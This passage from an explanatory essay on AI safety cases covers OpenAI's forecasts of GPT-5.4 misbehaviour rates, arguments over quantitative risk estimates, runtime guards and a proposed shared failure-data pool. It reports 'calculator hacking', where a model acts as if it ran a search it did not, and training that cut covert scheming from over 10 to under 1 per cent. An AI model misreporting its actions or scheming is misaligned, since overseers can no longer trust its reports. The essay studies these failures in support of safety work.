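| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Across three models, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, better than the typical factor of 3.2 for the SINCGARS radios. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor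 of about 2.5.

The researchers also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, and it did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did not do better on the average score that OpenAI had chosen in advance as its test. It was more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better in 8 of those 11 categories, but an engineer can't know before release which categories those will be.

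For the nine kinds of disallowed content that also appear in OpenAI's older tests, six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low and two were too high. A safety case that used the forecasts without a margin would have understated most of the rates.

Simulating an agent's session also requires simulating its tools' responses. OpenAI did this using about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When the simulator had access to the original code and records of past tool use, another model could no longer tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. This is encouraging, but simulated sessions can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate.

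### Whether rough numbers belong in a safety case

Both Wisakanto et al. and Touzet et al. want explicit estimates even where the data are poor. A developer who calls a risk "low" has also made an estimate, but nobody can check it or see which assumptions it depends on. Touzet et al. add that a regulator could compare explicit estimates with risk limits it had already set. They argue that a scenario without an estimate can't help anyone weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it.

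Other safety researchers put the argument first and the numbers second. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as uncertain as the most advanced AI models. Their main criticism of existing AI safety cases is that developers call a model safe because they found nothing wrong with it before release. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the danger, and testing is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record, from training onwards, what they did about each hazard and who accepted the remaining risk.

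Bloomfield and Rushby stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. An aircraft maker may have to show that a failure will not occur in the life of all aircraft of one type. By the 3/n rule, no feasible test could show that, so engineers rely on understanding how the design works. Developers seldom understand a trained model that well. When assurance for one component is weak, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding another to compensate, such as a "guard" that engineers can verify thoroughly and that checks the model's actions as it runs. They criticize the usual remedy, adjusting the model itself, because it relies on the model to safeguard against its own failures.

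Neither pair of arguments rules out numbers. Feakins and colleagues even suggest that AI could use an equivalent of safety integrity levels. A harsher objection is that an ungrounded number in a safety case does harm, because readers forget the range and compare the best estimate with a threshold. Analysts then have a reason to adjust the inputs until the total passes, as the US Department of Defense warned about MIL-HDBK-217. In the example of attacks on control systems, an expert who changed one guess from 0.01 to 0.001 would cut the result tenfold, and no reviewer could prove the new guess wrong.

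That is a good reason to distrust the total, but leaving numbers out doesn't remove the problem. Feakins and colleagues describe a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk. Nobody can responsibly do that without at least a rough idea of how often the model will meet situations like those in the tests. At 1 per cent, ten such situations a year would lead to one failure a decade, and a million a day would lead to 10,000 failures a day.

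Some developers avoid absolute rates by arguing that an AI system is no worse than what it replaces. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include a safety case template for this argument because many AI systems do work that has no stable standard of correctness. They apply their approach to a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. The comparison still needs data. If the AI and the human evaluators each make 10 mistakes in 1,000 bids, the AI's true error rate could still be almost one percentage point higher than the humans' rate.

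A rough estimate can settle a decision if the limit lies outside its range. The estimate for control systems ran from 0.0007 to 0.56 attacks a year. If a regulator tolerated no more than one attack in 10,000 years (0.0001 a year), the model would fail even at the bottom of the range, and better data would be unlikely to change that. If the limit were one attack in 100 years (0.01 a year), it would fall inside the range, and the estimate could not show whether the model met it. The developer would then have to add a safeguard whose effect engineers can measure, and should not present the best estimate as evidence of meeting the limit.

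### What a shared pool of AI failure data would need

Companies that use AI could replace some of the guesses by pooling their failure counts, as the oil companies did in OREDA. The records could follow the same plan:

| Record | Valve in OREDA | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Equipment class, boundary, operating conditions | Model version, standing instructions, tools, safeguards, type of use |
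| Exposure | Hours in service | Replies or tasks that somebody checked, for each version |
| Failure | Failure mode and severity | Kind of failure, severity, how somebody noticed it, any harm that followed |
| Maintenance | Repairs and planned work | Updates to the model, instructions or safeguards, with dates |

The dates when failure data were collected matter more for AI models than for valves. OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than between models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

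Exposure should count only the replies that somebody checked, because including unchecked replies makes the failure rate look too low, just as including untested valves does. Members would also have to state what they left out. OpenAI's production rates, for instance, exclude business customers, conversations with attached files and requests from other companies' programs.

A common list of failures is not enough if each member uses a different grader. The members could run their graders on the same conversations and publish how often they disagree. A public set such as WildChat would work for chatbots, although OpenAI's forecasts from it were off by an average factor of 2.4 and were less accurate than its forecasts from recent conversations.

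OREDA's confidentiality would be harder to copy for AI. Removing company names protects OREDA's members because several of them run similar valves. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so anyone who saw the model version would know whose record it was. Collecting the data from companies that use the models, such as banks, hospitals and chemical plants, may work better. There are many of them, they see the consequences of a failure, and each would count as a separate site. An analyst could then estimate separately how much failure rates vary between sites that use the same model and between models.

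Lee and colleagues propose a registry in which regulators could store and compare approved safety cases. It would hold arguments and evidence about each system. Failure counts, along with the exposure over which they were recorded, would be a natural addition.

Existing incident-reporting laws do not provide the data needed to calculate failure rates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Each report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Neither law requires developers to report the total number of conversations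 or tasks over which the incidents occurred, just as the US crash-reporting rules for driverless cars do not require the miles driven. Developers could easily supply a total for each model version because they already measure use to bill their customers.
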